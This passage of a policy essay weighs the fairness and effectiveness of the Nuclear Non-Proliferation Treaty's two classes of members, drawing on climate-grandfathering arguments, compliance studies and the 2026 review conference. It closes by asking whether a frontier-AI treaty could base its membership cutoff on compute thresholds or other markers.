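3. The early industrial countries met both conditions at first. England's first steam engine did no harm to anyone in Tuvalu.
4. When the spare capacity ran out, the commons had to close to new users, but the existing users kept their claims.

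Bovens compares basing countries' emission rights on their past emissions to licensing boats on a lake. People have kept boats there since 1800. When the lake becomes crowded around 1960, the boat owners get licences and newcomers have to buy one from them. He sees little wrong with that, but he thinks it would border on "moral madness" to fix American and Indian emission rights at, say, 100 to 1 per person because that was once the ratio of their emissions. Someone without a boat licence can find another hobby, whereas a country that cannot industrialise stays poor.

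Bovens lets claims from past use weaken over time. In an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, every well in a desert dries up except one. If the owner was merely lucky, he may not charge whatever he likes for water. He has a better case if his well survived because he looked after it, but Bovens adds that the owner's heirs cannot go on taking credit for his work. Bovens concludes that emission rights should start out very unequal and steadily converge, and that rich countries should also help pay for poor countries' cuts.

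In *What is grandfathering?*, Knight (2012) argues against Bovens's second premise. A right to claim part of a commons seems fair when everyone has it, but people born later find nothing left to claim. Bovens can reply that he already counts the latecomers' complaint among the reasons for convergence. That reply defends his policy better than his premise, because rights could start unequal and converge on the same timetable even if first use created no claim, provided that sudden cuts did enough harm.

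### The cost of giving up what one has

Knight (2013), *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, defends grandfathering on the grounds that people in high-emitting countries lose more when they have to cut their emissions to a given level, and that this loss counts morally. On this view, a country's past emissions are one reason to give it a larger share of future emissions, but other reasons can outweigh it.

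Suppose two equally rich countries emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must cut their total to 10. With equal shares, the first country would cut 5 tonnes and the second nothing. Knight would allow them something like 6 and 4 tonnes, so they would cut 4 and 1. If a poor country also has a claim, it would get more than either rich country, though slightly less when sharing with the high emitter than with the low one.

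Caney objected that grandfathering would lock poor countries into poverty and reward people for behaviour that caused the problem (quoted in Kamminga 2020, *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics*). Both objections are convincing against a rule based only on past emissions. Knight's version of grandfathering largely avoids the first because it puts poor countries' needs before rich countries' adjustment costs. He responds to the second by arguing that an individual commuter did not choose to live in a country built around cars.

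A referee put a harder case to Knight. A slave owner has no right to compensation for losing income from slaves, however much he depended on it. Knight answers that a slave owner sees the misery he causes every day, while the harm from driving to work is remote and hard to trace. Knight also considers men who lose privileges when an employer stops discriminating against women. He argues that they cannot ask the women to compensate them, but that the men who lose most may have a claim on the men who lose least.

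That example limits his argument a good deal. The cost of adjusting may justify treating Australia and Germany differently, since they are about equally rich but Australians emit twice as much per person. The Montreal Protocol's 1986 baseline treated rich countries in roughly this way. But the cost of adjusting does little to justify favoring either country over Bangladesh.

**Settled expectations** also give those who came first a limited claim. Rudolf Schuessler, as summarised by Kamminga, argues that people had the bad luck to learn about global warming, around 1990, when their economies already depended on fossil fuels. They therefore deserve time to adapt, but less of it as the years pass. The five nuclear-weapon states could have made a similar argument in 1968. They have since had 58 years, and they signed a promise to negotiate towards disarmament, so they can hardly say that they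 never expected to give anything up. The treaty's other members have expectations too. Tannenwald quotes an Egyptian ambassador, Hisham Badr, as saying that countries in the Middle East felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized".

### Why a bomb is different from a tonne of carbon

Most of Bovens's argument fails for nuclear weapons. Early steam engines did no noticeable harm, but bombs are made to threaten harm, so their first owners had no innocent period in which to build up a claim. There is also no safe total to share out, and equal shares would mean a bomb for every country or for none. When countries divide a carbon budget, each tonne given to one leaves less for the others. A sixth nuclear power takes nothing from the arsenals of the first five, but it adds to the danger for everyone.

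Knight's point about what heavy emitters stand to lose applies partly to nuclear weapons. A nuclear power that disarms may face a rival that has cheated. But India would have taken a comparable risk by renouncing the bomb while China kept one. A heavy emitter stands to lose factories and habits that a light emitter never had, whereas a country that disarms and one that never arms both go without the same protection. The risk is a reason to disarm slowly and with inspections, but it doesn't justify valuing the security of the five recognized nuclear powers above India's.

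The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* suggests that it is better to compare people's access to heating, transport and food than their emissions, which matter to them only because they make these things possible. If two people live equally well, and one uses solar power while the other burns gas, the first has no complaint about emitting less. By the same reasoning, a country without nuclear weapons would have little to complain about if it were as safe as one that had them. The NPT does badly by this standard. As Tannenwald points out, some states have their own weapons and NATO members are protected by an ally's, while the rest have to rely on law and other countries' restraint. By contrast, the treaties on chemical and biological weapons impose the same ban on every party.

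Frontier AI resembles both carbon emissions and weapons in some ways. Hospitals and companies can come to depend on a model much as they depend on electricity, and a sudden limit on its use would hurt them, which is a reason to give them time to adjust. A model that could help someone design a pathogen is more like a weapon, and building it first does not entitle a government to keep it.

### Joseph Nye's four conditions

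Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had worked on non-proliferation in the Carter administration, defended the treaty's two classes in a 1985 article, *NPT: The Logic of Inequality*. In a later column in the Taipei Times (2005), he argued that each new nuclear state makes an accident, a mishandled crisis or a theft by terrorists more likely. Those risks fall on other countries, which may refuse to bear them, so in his view sovereignty does not give a government the right to build a bomb.

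The same reasoning would seem to count against the five. Nye thought that other countries could accept unequal possession if those with the weapons

- kept them only for self-defence;
- took special steps to make their use less likely;
- used them to help preserve the independence of all states, and not to expand their own power;
- reduced their arsenals as political conditions allowed.

In 2005 Nye judged that the NPT came close to reflecting these conditions. Russia has since failed the first and third by invading Ukraine and making nuclear threats. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a reply to Nye's later work, points out that these actions broke Russia's assurances to non-nuclear states in general.

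The record on the second condition is mixed. The five have stopped testing, but only China promises unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons first.

The United States and Russia met the fourth condition for a long time by scrapping most of their Cold War warheads. But Tannenwald notes that the Obama administration ratified a modest arms treaty with Russia while committing to an expensive modernisation programme. She also notes that Britain and France signed a fifty-year pact on maintaining their stockpiles. China has been enlarging its arsenal. The fourth condition is also hard to fail, because the five themselves decide what political circumstances allow. Nye read the treaty as requiring prompt disarmament only if that would make the world more stable. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), he still thought abolition might be a worthy long-term goal, but unlikely soon.

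Nye's argument does not imply that Russia's failure entitles other states to build nuclear weapons. A new Iranian bomb would endanger third countries however badly Russia behaved. Russia's failure weakens the case for letting it keep its status, but the treaty has no procedure for removing that status.

### The date, and who caused the danger

None of Nye's conditions requires a country to have tested a bomb before 1967, and India could meet them at least as well as Russia has. His argument supports keeping the number of nuclear powers small, but not limiting them to these five in particular.

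A few months after India's 1998 nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, argued in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998) that the non-proliferation rules legitimized the weapons of the Security Council's five permanent members while everyone else was lectured on disarmament. If deterrence worked in the West, he asked, why would it not work in India? His complaint rests on the ordinary idea that fairness means treating like cases alike. India had long objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds.

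A defender of the cutoff can answer that any attempt to stop the spread of weapons has to start on some date, and that waiting for a perfect one would have let more countries qualify. That is a good reason to have a cutoff, but a much weaker reason to let the countries that met it keep their advantage forever. Knight makes a related point about emissions, that there is no morally important difference between what a country did 364 days ago and what it did 365 days ago.

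According to a summary of his article, Singh said India wanted either global disarmament or equal security for all. If equal security means that any country may have a bomb, Nye's argument about third parties is a strong reply, since the neighbours of both India and Pakistan would bear the extra risk. But his argument does not answer the demand for disarmament. India's tests were also hard to reconcile with its own principles. A critic in Himal, a South Asian magazine, recalled that India had called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent" and had long denied that nuclear weapons were a legitimate answer to threats.

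Caney's objection to rewarding those who caused the problem seems to apply even more strongly to weapons than to carbon. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of the world's nuclear warheads. The United States is also the only country to have used any in war, which President Obama said gave it a moral responsibility to act. Nye's defence is that the available choices were poor. People deciding in 1939 might have preferred that nobody invent the bomb, but still have approved the American project if they knew that Hitler's Germany would otherwise build it first.

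That may excuse the first bomb, but Germany had surrendered before the United States tested it, and the tens of thousands built later need a different justification. Responsibility for reducing a danger also doesn't depend entirely on blame. Bovens likewise thinks that countries exceeded the safe limit for carbon before anyone knew there was one, and that they still owe something for it.

### What consent can justify

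The simplest defence of the NPT is that its members agreed to it. Nobody forced Mexico to sign, and any party can leave on three months' notice. A government that accepts a lower status in exchange for inspections of its neighbours may have made a good bargain.

But consent counts for less if refusing would have been very costly. Knight likens a climate deal to a protection racket when big emitters impose it by threatening to stay out. A shopkeeper may be right to pay, but that does not make the demand fair. Italy could similarly argue that its ratification of the NPT does not make the treaty fair, because its uranium suppliers had made deliveries conditional on ratification.

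The suppliers would reply that a seller may choose its customers, and that refusing to sell uranium is different from destroying someone's property. This argument is fairly strong, since Italy had no general right to Canadian uranium. It is weaker if the sellers had encouraged Italy to build reactors that needed their fuel and then changed the terms. Pressure can make consent count for less without making it meaningless, and Italy also wanted things from the treaty for reasons that did not depend on any supplier's threats.

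Consent also covers only what a country agreed to. Arab members backed the treaty's 1995 extension because they wanted a Middle East without nuclear weapons, but a conference on it planned for 2012 never took place, and the Egyptian delegation walked out of a treaty meeting the following spring. South Korea gave up the bomb, but the United States was later unwilling to let it enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, although Japan could do both. Countries outside the treaty, such as India, never agreed to any of it, so the treaty's defenders need Nye's argument about risk to answer them.

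Buchanan and Keohane thought an institution could deserve support without being fully just. Two of their tests give different results for the NPT. It probably passes the test of doing more good than any feasible alternative, because ending it would be likely to produce more nuclear powers and no more disarmament. It does badly on the test of whether its conduct matches its declared aims, because the modernisation programmes are at odds with the promise in Article VI. Members therefore have good reason both to keep obeying the ban on new weapons and to reject the claim that the five are entitled to theirs.

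### What an end date changes

Tannenwald thinks a treaty can have unequal duties if there is a principle behind them, and that in the NPT the principle is that the inequality is temporary. The end may be distant, she writes, but "it cannot be nonexistent".

An end date limits the extra emissions that a grandfathered allowance permits. Suppose each person in a rich country emits 10 tonnes a year, and each person elsewhere emits 2. If the rich country keeps its allowance, each of its people emits 8 tonnes more than others every year, indefinitely. If the allowance falls in a straight line to 2 tonnes per person over 20 years, the extra emissions total 80 tonnes per person and then stop. Other countries can put a price on 80 tonnes and ask for payment. They also know what they are agreeing to, which makes their consent more meaningful.

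An arbitrary starting date matters less when there is an end date, because the starting date then affects only how long a country has an advantage. An end date also answers much of Knight's objection about people born later, because they will eventually live under the same limits as everyone else. The Montreal Protocol went further and gave the extra time to the countries that had done least to damage the ozone layer, so Caney's objection to rewarding the culprits hardly applies to it.

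Even with equal final limits, countries that industrialised early keep the wealth they gained, which is why Bovens wants them to pay as well as cut emissions. Governments can also postpone promised deadlines, as WTO members did three times with the patent exemption. A delay is much easier to defend when harm builds up slowly. Scientists could estimate the damage that ten more years of CFCs did to the ozone layer, but a single nuclear war or release of an engineered pathogen during a grace period could do more harm than the treaty was meant to prevent.

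For dangers of that kind, the ban has to apply to newcomers at once, and a fair delay gives those who already have the weapon a deadline for giving it up. The NPT banned newcomers from acquiring nuclear weapons but set no deadline for the states that already had them, so the other members can complain about the pace of disarmament but cannot show that it is late.

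## Whether unequal status weakens compliance

Governments began complaining about the NPT's two classes of members before the treaty was finished. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, but joined in 1995 with the classes unchanged. A complaint does a treaty little harm unless the government acts on it by building the banned weapon, leaving, or refusing to let the rules become stricter. The evidence differs considerably among these three responses. Resentment can weaken compliance only if the treaty was restraining governments in the first place.

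### Whether the NPT restrained anyone

Four countries had nuclear weapons in 1963, and nine have them now. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that dozens of others could build a bomb, but that no country has built one while inside the treaty and under its inspections. Iraq came close. In 1991 coalition forces found that it had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

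Sceptics reply that most of the countries that joined did not want a bomb anyway. Suppose 20 out of 100 countries want nuclear weapons. Each of the 20 has a 10% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, and the other 80 never start one. If all 80 join the treaty along with five of the 20, about 0.6% of members start a programme each year, compared with 10% of outsiders. The treaty looks very effective, even though it has not changed anyone's behaviour.

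Researchers have struggled with this problem in statistical studies. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 such studies, of which six found less proliferation among NPT members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to avoid this problem in their 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* For each country in each year, they estimated how likely the country was to ratify the treaty, then matched observations inside the treaty with observations outside it that had a very similar likelihood. In the example above, that would mean comparing the five members that want a bomb with the 15 outsiders that want one. Both groups start programmes at the same rate, so the false effect would disappear.

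An effect remained in the real data. In Fuhrmann and Lupu's model, the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons is 6.65% for a country outside the treaty, almost six times the 1.14% for a member.

The method works only if the model accounts for which governments want a bomb, and those governments have strong reasons to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this, though their checks suggest that the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. There are also so few nuclear programmes, most of them secret, that dating one or two differently can change a study's findings. CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can settle the question.

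The histories of individual countries add some evidence that the treaty encouraged restraint. Italy, Japan and South Korea all had some interest in the bomb, and South Korea was running a secret weapons programme when it ratified. But their suppliers were also pressing them to show restraint, so it can't all be credited to the treaty.

A treaty may be useful even if it only sorts countries by what they already want. Political scientist Kaplow (2015) argues that several such agreements together can reveal governments' preferences and so affect other states' behavior.

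The NPT therefore probably restrained some of its members, so a two-tier order can work. None of these studies can show whether a treaty with equal duties would have worked better, because the nuclear powers have never joined one.

### Disarmament and the decision to build a bomb

The NPT has had the same two classes of member since 1970, so the division cannot explain why a member complies in one decade and cheats in the next. The behaviour of the five nuclear-weapon states has varied more. If resentment matters, other countries should cooperate more when the five seem serious about disarming.

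In a secret estimate of 1958, ten years before the treaty, American intelligence agencies predicted that a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests would discourage other countries from building bombs. They expected the effect to be "transitory" unless the superpowers also made progress on disarmament. Ploughshares' *The Impact of Nuclear Posture on Non-Proliferation* quotes the estimate.

In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf (2012) collected the arguments for and against a link between the two. He thought both sides had treated the answer as obvious. His shorter version for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, distinguishes two ways the link could work. The conduct of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states could lead another country to seek a bomb, or it could make other countries less willing to help enforce the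 rules, so that a government that already wanted a bomb would face fewer obstacles.

There is little evidence that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states drive others to build nuclear weapons. From 1945 to 2011, the size of the American arsenal had no detectable relationship with whether other states explored, sought or acquired them. Nor did it affect how governments voted on proliferation in the UN Security Council. Most countries that have sought a bomb since 1970 had a dangerous neighbour, or a quarrel with the United States, that explains the decision more simply.

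Knopf answers that other governments judge the five by signs that they intend to keep nuclear weapons for good, such as the US Senate's failure to ratify the test ban, rather than by the number of warheads they hold. He may well be right, but his answer makes the theory harder to test, since intentions are much harder to measure than stockpiles.

He also considered whether disarmament could encourage proliferation, since an ally that relies on American nuclear weapons might want its own if the United States gave them up. His research on security promises suggested that allies care less about the size of the arsenal than about their relationship with the United States. On balance, he expected that a commitment to disarm would help non-proliferation, but only modestly.

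Kaplow (2014) offers an explanation for changes in compliance that doesn't depend on the two classes. He argues that governments learn from the treaty's track record and are less inclined to keep the rules after others have broken them. He found strong support for this in data on violations of the non-proliferation rules. If he is right, cheating by Iraq or North Korea would damage the treaty even if the five nuclear-weapon states were disarming on schedule.

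### Why some countries refuse stricter inspections

Resentment has a clearer effect on whether states accept new duties. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA drew up the additional protocol in 1997 to give inspectors wider powers. The treaty does not explicitly require it. The five nuclear-weapon states have repeatedly called on every country to accept it, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), while some countries without nuclear weapons consider it unnecessary and burdensome. An older NTI paper names Brazil, Egypt and Syria as countries that had said they did not intend to accept it.

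For *Are New Nuclear Bargains Attainable?*, Choubey (2008) interviewed foreign ministry officials from sixteen states without nuclear weapons, including several American allies. At the time, Washington hoped that new steps on disarmament would win support for new non-proliferation rules. The officials called that bargain unfair. The five nuclear-weapon states had already promised to disarm in exchange for the original treaty, and the officials thought these states were now trying to trade the same promise for new rules. At a discussion of the report, the Brazilian diplomat Achilles Zaluar said the five must first carry out the thirteen disarmament steps they had agreed to in 2000 (Carnegie Endowment, *Are New Nuclear Bargains Attainable?*, 2008).

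The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, argues that its members have already given up the nuclear option and that a voluntary measure should not become a legal duty for them. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil also opposes making the protocol compulsory.

Knopf considers unfairness the strongest reason to expect a link between disarmament and non-proliferation. Psychological research shows that people react strongly when someone breaks a bargain with them, and may refuse to cooperate even when refusing leaves them somewhat worse off. A government could therefore turn down stricter inspections even though it would be safer if everyone accepted them.

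Governments do not always act for the reasons they give in these interviews and statements. Brazil hid parts of its uranium centrifuges from inspectors in 2004, saying that it wanted to protect its technology. A government with industrial secrets would find slow disarmament a convenient reason to refuse wider inspections. Israel's nuclear weapons are a major reason for Egypt's refusal.

Most countries have accepted the protocol anyway. At the end of 2024 it was in force in 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons (73%), according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the basic inspection agreement. *Mixed Success in Promoting a New Safeguards Agreement* (Gibbons, 2022) examines how Japan, Indonesia and Egypt decided whether to accept the protocol. Indonesia had led the 1995 attempt to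 keep the NPT temporary, yet it accepted the protocol in 1999. Resentment seems to have made a minority of states firmer in their refusal without preventing the stricter standard from spreading.

### The 2026 review conference

After four weeks of talks in New York, the NPT's members failed on 22 May 2026 to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The talks broke down over a sentence in paragraph 15, "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

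Meanwhile, the five nuclear-weapon states had cut much of the text on disarmament. The Arms Control Association reports that they disagreed about one another's arsenals but worked together to remove specific commitments. The first draft had criticised the expansion and modernisation of arsenals, affirmed that making the treaty permanent did not entitle the five to keep their weapons permanently, and called for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which had expired in February. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the last draft contained none of these passages. That draft called only for "constructive dialogue", which it said could help future arms control talks.

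The other members did win one argument. The United States tried to delete the text supporting the test-ban treaty, and they kept it in.

The conference president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, said no single state had blocked agreement. He had seen that there was no consensus, so he had not put the draft forward. He said more than one section had caused difficulties, but the sentence on Iran was "a very important reason" for the failure.

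Outside observers disagree about how much that sentence explains. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and concludes that these conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also calls the Iran conflict the main cause, but it adds that another dispute might have ended the talks even without it, and it treats the five nuclear-weapon states' resistance to disarmament language as a second serious problem.

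Others see the quarrel over Iran as a symptom of wider problems. In *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), published by the British security think tank BASIC, Alexis Cudey argues that the imbalance between the two classes erodes the treaty's authority more than any one crisis does, and that demands for restraint now go in only one direction. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, says that the focus on Iran hid disagreement on many issues and the weakness of an already modest draft. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, also note how quickly people blamed the failure on one paragraph. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, written at the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, finds divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

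Cudey's explanation fits the mood of the conference better than its outcome, because the states with most reason to resent the treaty did not cause the talks to fail. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa complained afterwards that many non-nuclear states had been flexible and that the five nuclear-weapon states should have been more so. A nuclear-weapon state was at the centre of the deadlock in 2015, 2022 and 2026. The United States blocked agreement in 2015, and Russia did so in 2022. In 2026 the United States said it was ready to accept the last draft, but only after insisting on words that Iran was certain to refuse.

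Still, Viet never put the draft to the conference, so nobody knows whether a country angry about disarmament would have blocked it. Such anger did contribute to earlier failures, including at three of the first five review conferences.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned after the 2026 conference that the five were wrong to assume that others would keep their side of the treaty regardless, though nearly all the other parties have kept it so far.

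### Iran and the threat to leave

North Korea is the only country that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and Wan notes that none has followed since 2003. Three of the treaty's sharpest critics, France, China and Brazil, joined it in the 1990s.

Iran could be the next to leave the treaty. It was still a member in late 2026, but some of its members of parliament wanted to withdraw. The United States and Israel had attacked it in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026. According to Arms Control Today, the IAEA had also reported Iran to the Security Council. *Out of the Ashes* (Arms Control Today, October 2026) warned that the treaty's review process was becoming irrelevant.

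An Iranian withdrawal would be poor evidence that states leave the treaty because they resent its two classes. At the review conference, Iran's delegate spoke about the people killed in the attacks before accusing the United States, Britain and France of violating their duty to disarm. The risk of further bombing is a stronger reason to want a deterrent than the wording of Article VI. If Iran wanted to build a bomb, it would also have a practical reason to end inspections. The danger and the unequal treatment are connected, however, because one of the countries that bombed Iran's inspected sites is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and the other has nuclear weapons but is outside the treaty.

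### A ban for everyone

The most organised protest against the NPT's two classes of state is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries adopted in July 2017. It forbids every party to make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear power may join if it agrees to destroy its arsenal by a deadline. The treaty therefore has the single rule for all parties and the deadline for disarmament that critics say the NPT lacks.

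The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in January 2021. By September 2025 it had 74 parties, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined, nor has any NATO member, so the treaty has not removed any warheads. Its first review conference was due in New York in November 2026, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Failure Not an Option* (2026), which praises the ban's supporters for finding strength in numbers.

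Some governments feared that the ban treaty would draw countries away from the NPT, but no country has left because of it. It requires its parties to keep at least the inspections they already accept, and it leaves their duties under other agreements in place. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa are among the most active members of both treaties. Their resentment has led them to make an additional promise not to have nuclear weapons.

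The ban may still weaken the NPT in the long run by giving frustrated governments somewhere else to direct their effort. It also gives them a way to protest without breaking or leaving the NPT.

### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

The clearest case of a country leaving a treaty over its lower status involves the Washington Naval Treaty, which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in February 1922. After the First World War, the first three had all been building battleships they could hardly afford. The treaty capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships and other capital ships, roughly in line with the strength of the existing fleets.

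| Country | Capital ships, total tons | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

Japan had wanted 70%. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Japan's negotiators accepted 60%, partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, also knew that the United States could build far more ships than Japan without limits in place. Other officers regarded 60% as a danger and a humiliation.

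A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended limits to smaller warships and gave Japan somewhat better ratios for some of them. It caused uproar in Japan, and that November an ultranationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who had supported it. In 1934 Japan demanded equality through a common upper limit for the largest navies. The United States and Britain refused, and on 29 December Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. Under its terms, notice by one country ended the treaty for all five, so every limit expired at the end of 1936. The NPT is sturdier in this respect, because it continues for the remaining members when one leaves.

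Japan's own words support the explanation from status. It asked for an equal limit and left when it did not get one.

The rival explanation is that Japan left the naval treaties because it was expanding in Asia. Its army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1933 the government announced that it was leaving the League of Nations, which had condemned the seizure. In 1937 Japan began a full-scale war against China. The United States was the power most likely to interfere, and a Japanese fleet 60% the size of the American one might not have been enough to stop it. Under this explanation, demanding equality was a respectable way for the government to seek more ships.

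The timing suggests that Japan gave notice to end the treaty more because of its expansionist aims than its unequal status. Its capital-ship ratio had not changed between 1922 and 1934, but its foreign policy and the power of its military at home had. France and Italy were each allowed little more than half of Japan's tonnage, and France particularly disliked having the same limit as Italy, yet neither gave notice.

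Resentment probably mattered most inside Japan. Officers who opposed the limits could present them as a national insult, which was easier to explain to the public than a calculation about tonnage, and politicians who defended the limits risked their lives. Abandoning the limits was also a bad military choice, because it freed the United States from its own limits, and in 1940 Congress approved a 70% expansion of the American fleet.

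### When a grievance and a threat coincide

Japan in 1934 and India before its tests each had both a complaint about unequal treatment and a powerful opponent, as Iran does today. The two are especially hard to separate in India's case because China was both its rival and a beneficiary of the NPT's cutoff. Even a government in that position may not know which mattered more.

South America comes closer to a fair test, because its countries have had decades of peace and very little reason to want a bomb. Many of them still give slow disarmament as one of their main reasons for hesitating over new non-proliferation duties, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Fear of an enemy can't easily explain their hesitation, although Brazil's wish to protect its technology might. But unequal status alone does not predict what a country will do. Mexico and Brazil were in the same class under the NPT and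 in the same quiet region, yet Mexico helped to write the treaty and Brazil stayed out of it for thirty years.

The risk of acting on a grievance probably explains much of the pattern. A government risks little by refusing an extra inspection agreement, and a country without nuclear allies risks almost nothing by signing the ban treaty. Leaving the NPT would alarm a country's neighbours and could cut off its reactor fuel, while building a bomb could bring sanctions or an attack. Resentment alone has been enough to prompt low-risk protests, but in the cases where a country left a treaty or built the bomb, there was also a conflict that could explain the decision without resentment.

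## What an AI membership cutoff could be tied to

A nuclear explosion was a convenient event for the NPT's negotiators to base their cutoff on. Other governments could usually detect one from abroad, by the tremor or the radioactive debris, and a country without a bomb could not fake one. Only states had carried out such explosions. Having tested a bomb also remained significant, since a bomb that worked in 1964 would still be a nuclear weapon thirty years later.

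Negotiators who wanted a similar cutoff for frontier AI could tie it to a training run above some level of compute, a benchmark score, ownership of AI chips, the ability to make them, or the release of a capable model. None of these works as well as a nuclear explosion, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty uses for its cutoff.

| Marker | Visible from outside? | Hard to fake? | Held by a state? | Meaningful years later? |
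|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training run above a compute level | Poorly | No | Rarely | No |
| Benchmark score | Yes, for a public model | Only with secret questions | Rarely | No |
| Owning chips | Large sites, yes | Partly | Rarely | Only if the number keeps rising |
| Making chips | Yes | Yes | Rarely, but factories cannot easily move | Probably until about 2030 |
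| Releasing a model's weights | Yes | Fairly | Rarely | No |

### A training run is hard to see

Compute is a natural candidate because large training runs need thousands of expensive chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that uses compute. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of more advanced AI.

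Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. The run would need about 3,200 H100s for 90 days.

Outsiders can find a building that holds that many chips. In *Huawei Horinger*, the research institute Epoch AI used satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. In theory, the site could do a 10^25 training run in less than four days, but it would be hard to tell from satellite images whether it had done one or had spent the whole year answering users' questions. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Reuters reported that Huawei chips had been used for some of the training. But Huawei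 did not specify which stage, as Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, and some stages take far less compute than others.

Having the finished model doesn't settle the question either, because the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training data can't be read from it. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying that number by the parameters the model uses for each token, and then by six. Anyone can download Amazon's Ergo and find that it has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses about 55 billion for each token. If Amazon trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the run took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. With 40 trillion tokens it took about 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the cutoff.

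The United States would qualify through other companies' models anyway, but France might not. Its leading developer, Mistral, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). France's membership could depend on a number that only Mistral can supply, and both France and Mistral would have a reason to exaggerate it.

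### Why a compute line decays

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, through better algorithms and better training data. If the compute needed halves every T months, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

t = T × log₂(C₀ / C₁)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates a widely quoted 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP would need only 10^24 after about 27 months (3.32 halvings).

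More recent estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found an improvement of about 3× a year, close to the older figure. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate still. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a reply to the Epoch AI argument, estimates only 1.6× a year, but it holds the training data and model size fixed, which leaves out some of the improvement that the others count.

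| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Halving time | Time for 10^25 to become 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 18 months | 59 months |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2× | 12 months | 40 months |
| The 2024 estimate | 2.8× | 8 months | 27 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50× | 2.1 months | 7 months |
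| MIRI | 60× | 2 months | 7 months |

Suppose a treaty recognised the states whose companies had completed a 10^25 FLOP training run by the end of 2026 and limited all other states to 10^24. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a state outside the group could match the models that met the cutoff by March 2029 without breaking its limit. At Epoch AI's best guess for the rate, it could do so by the end of 2027. The NPT differs because it bars non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring a bomb, however easy bombs become to make.

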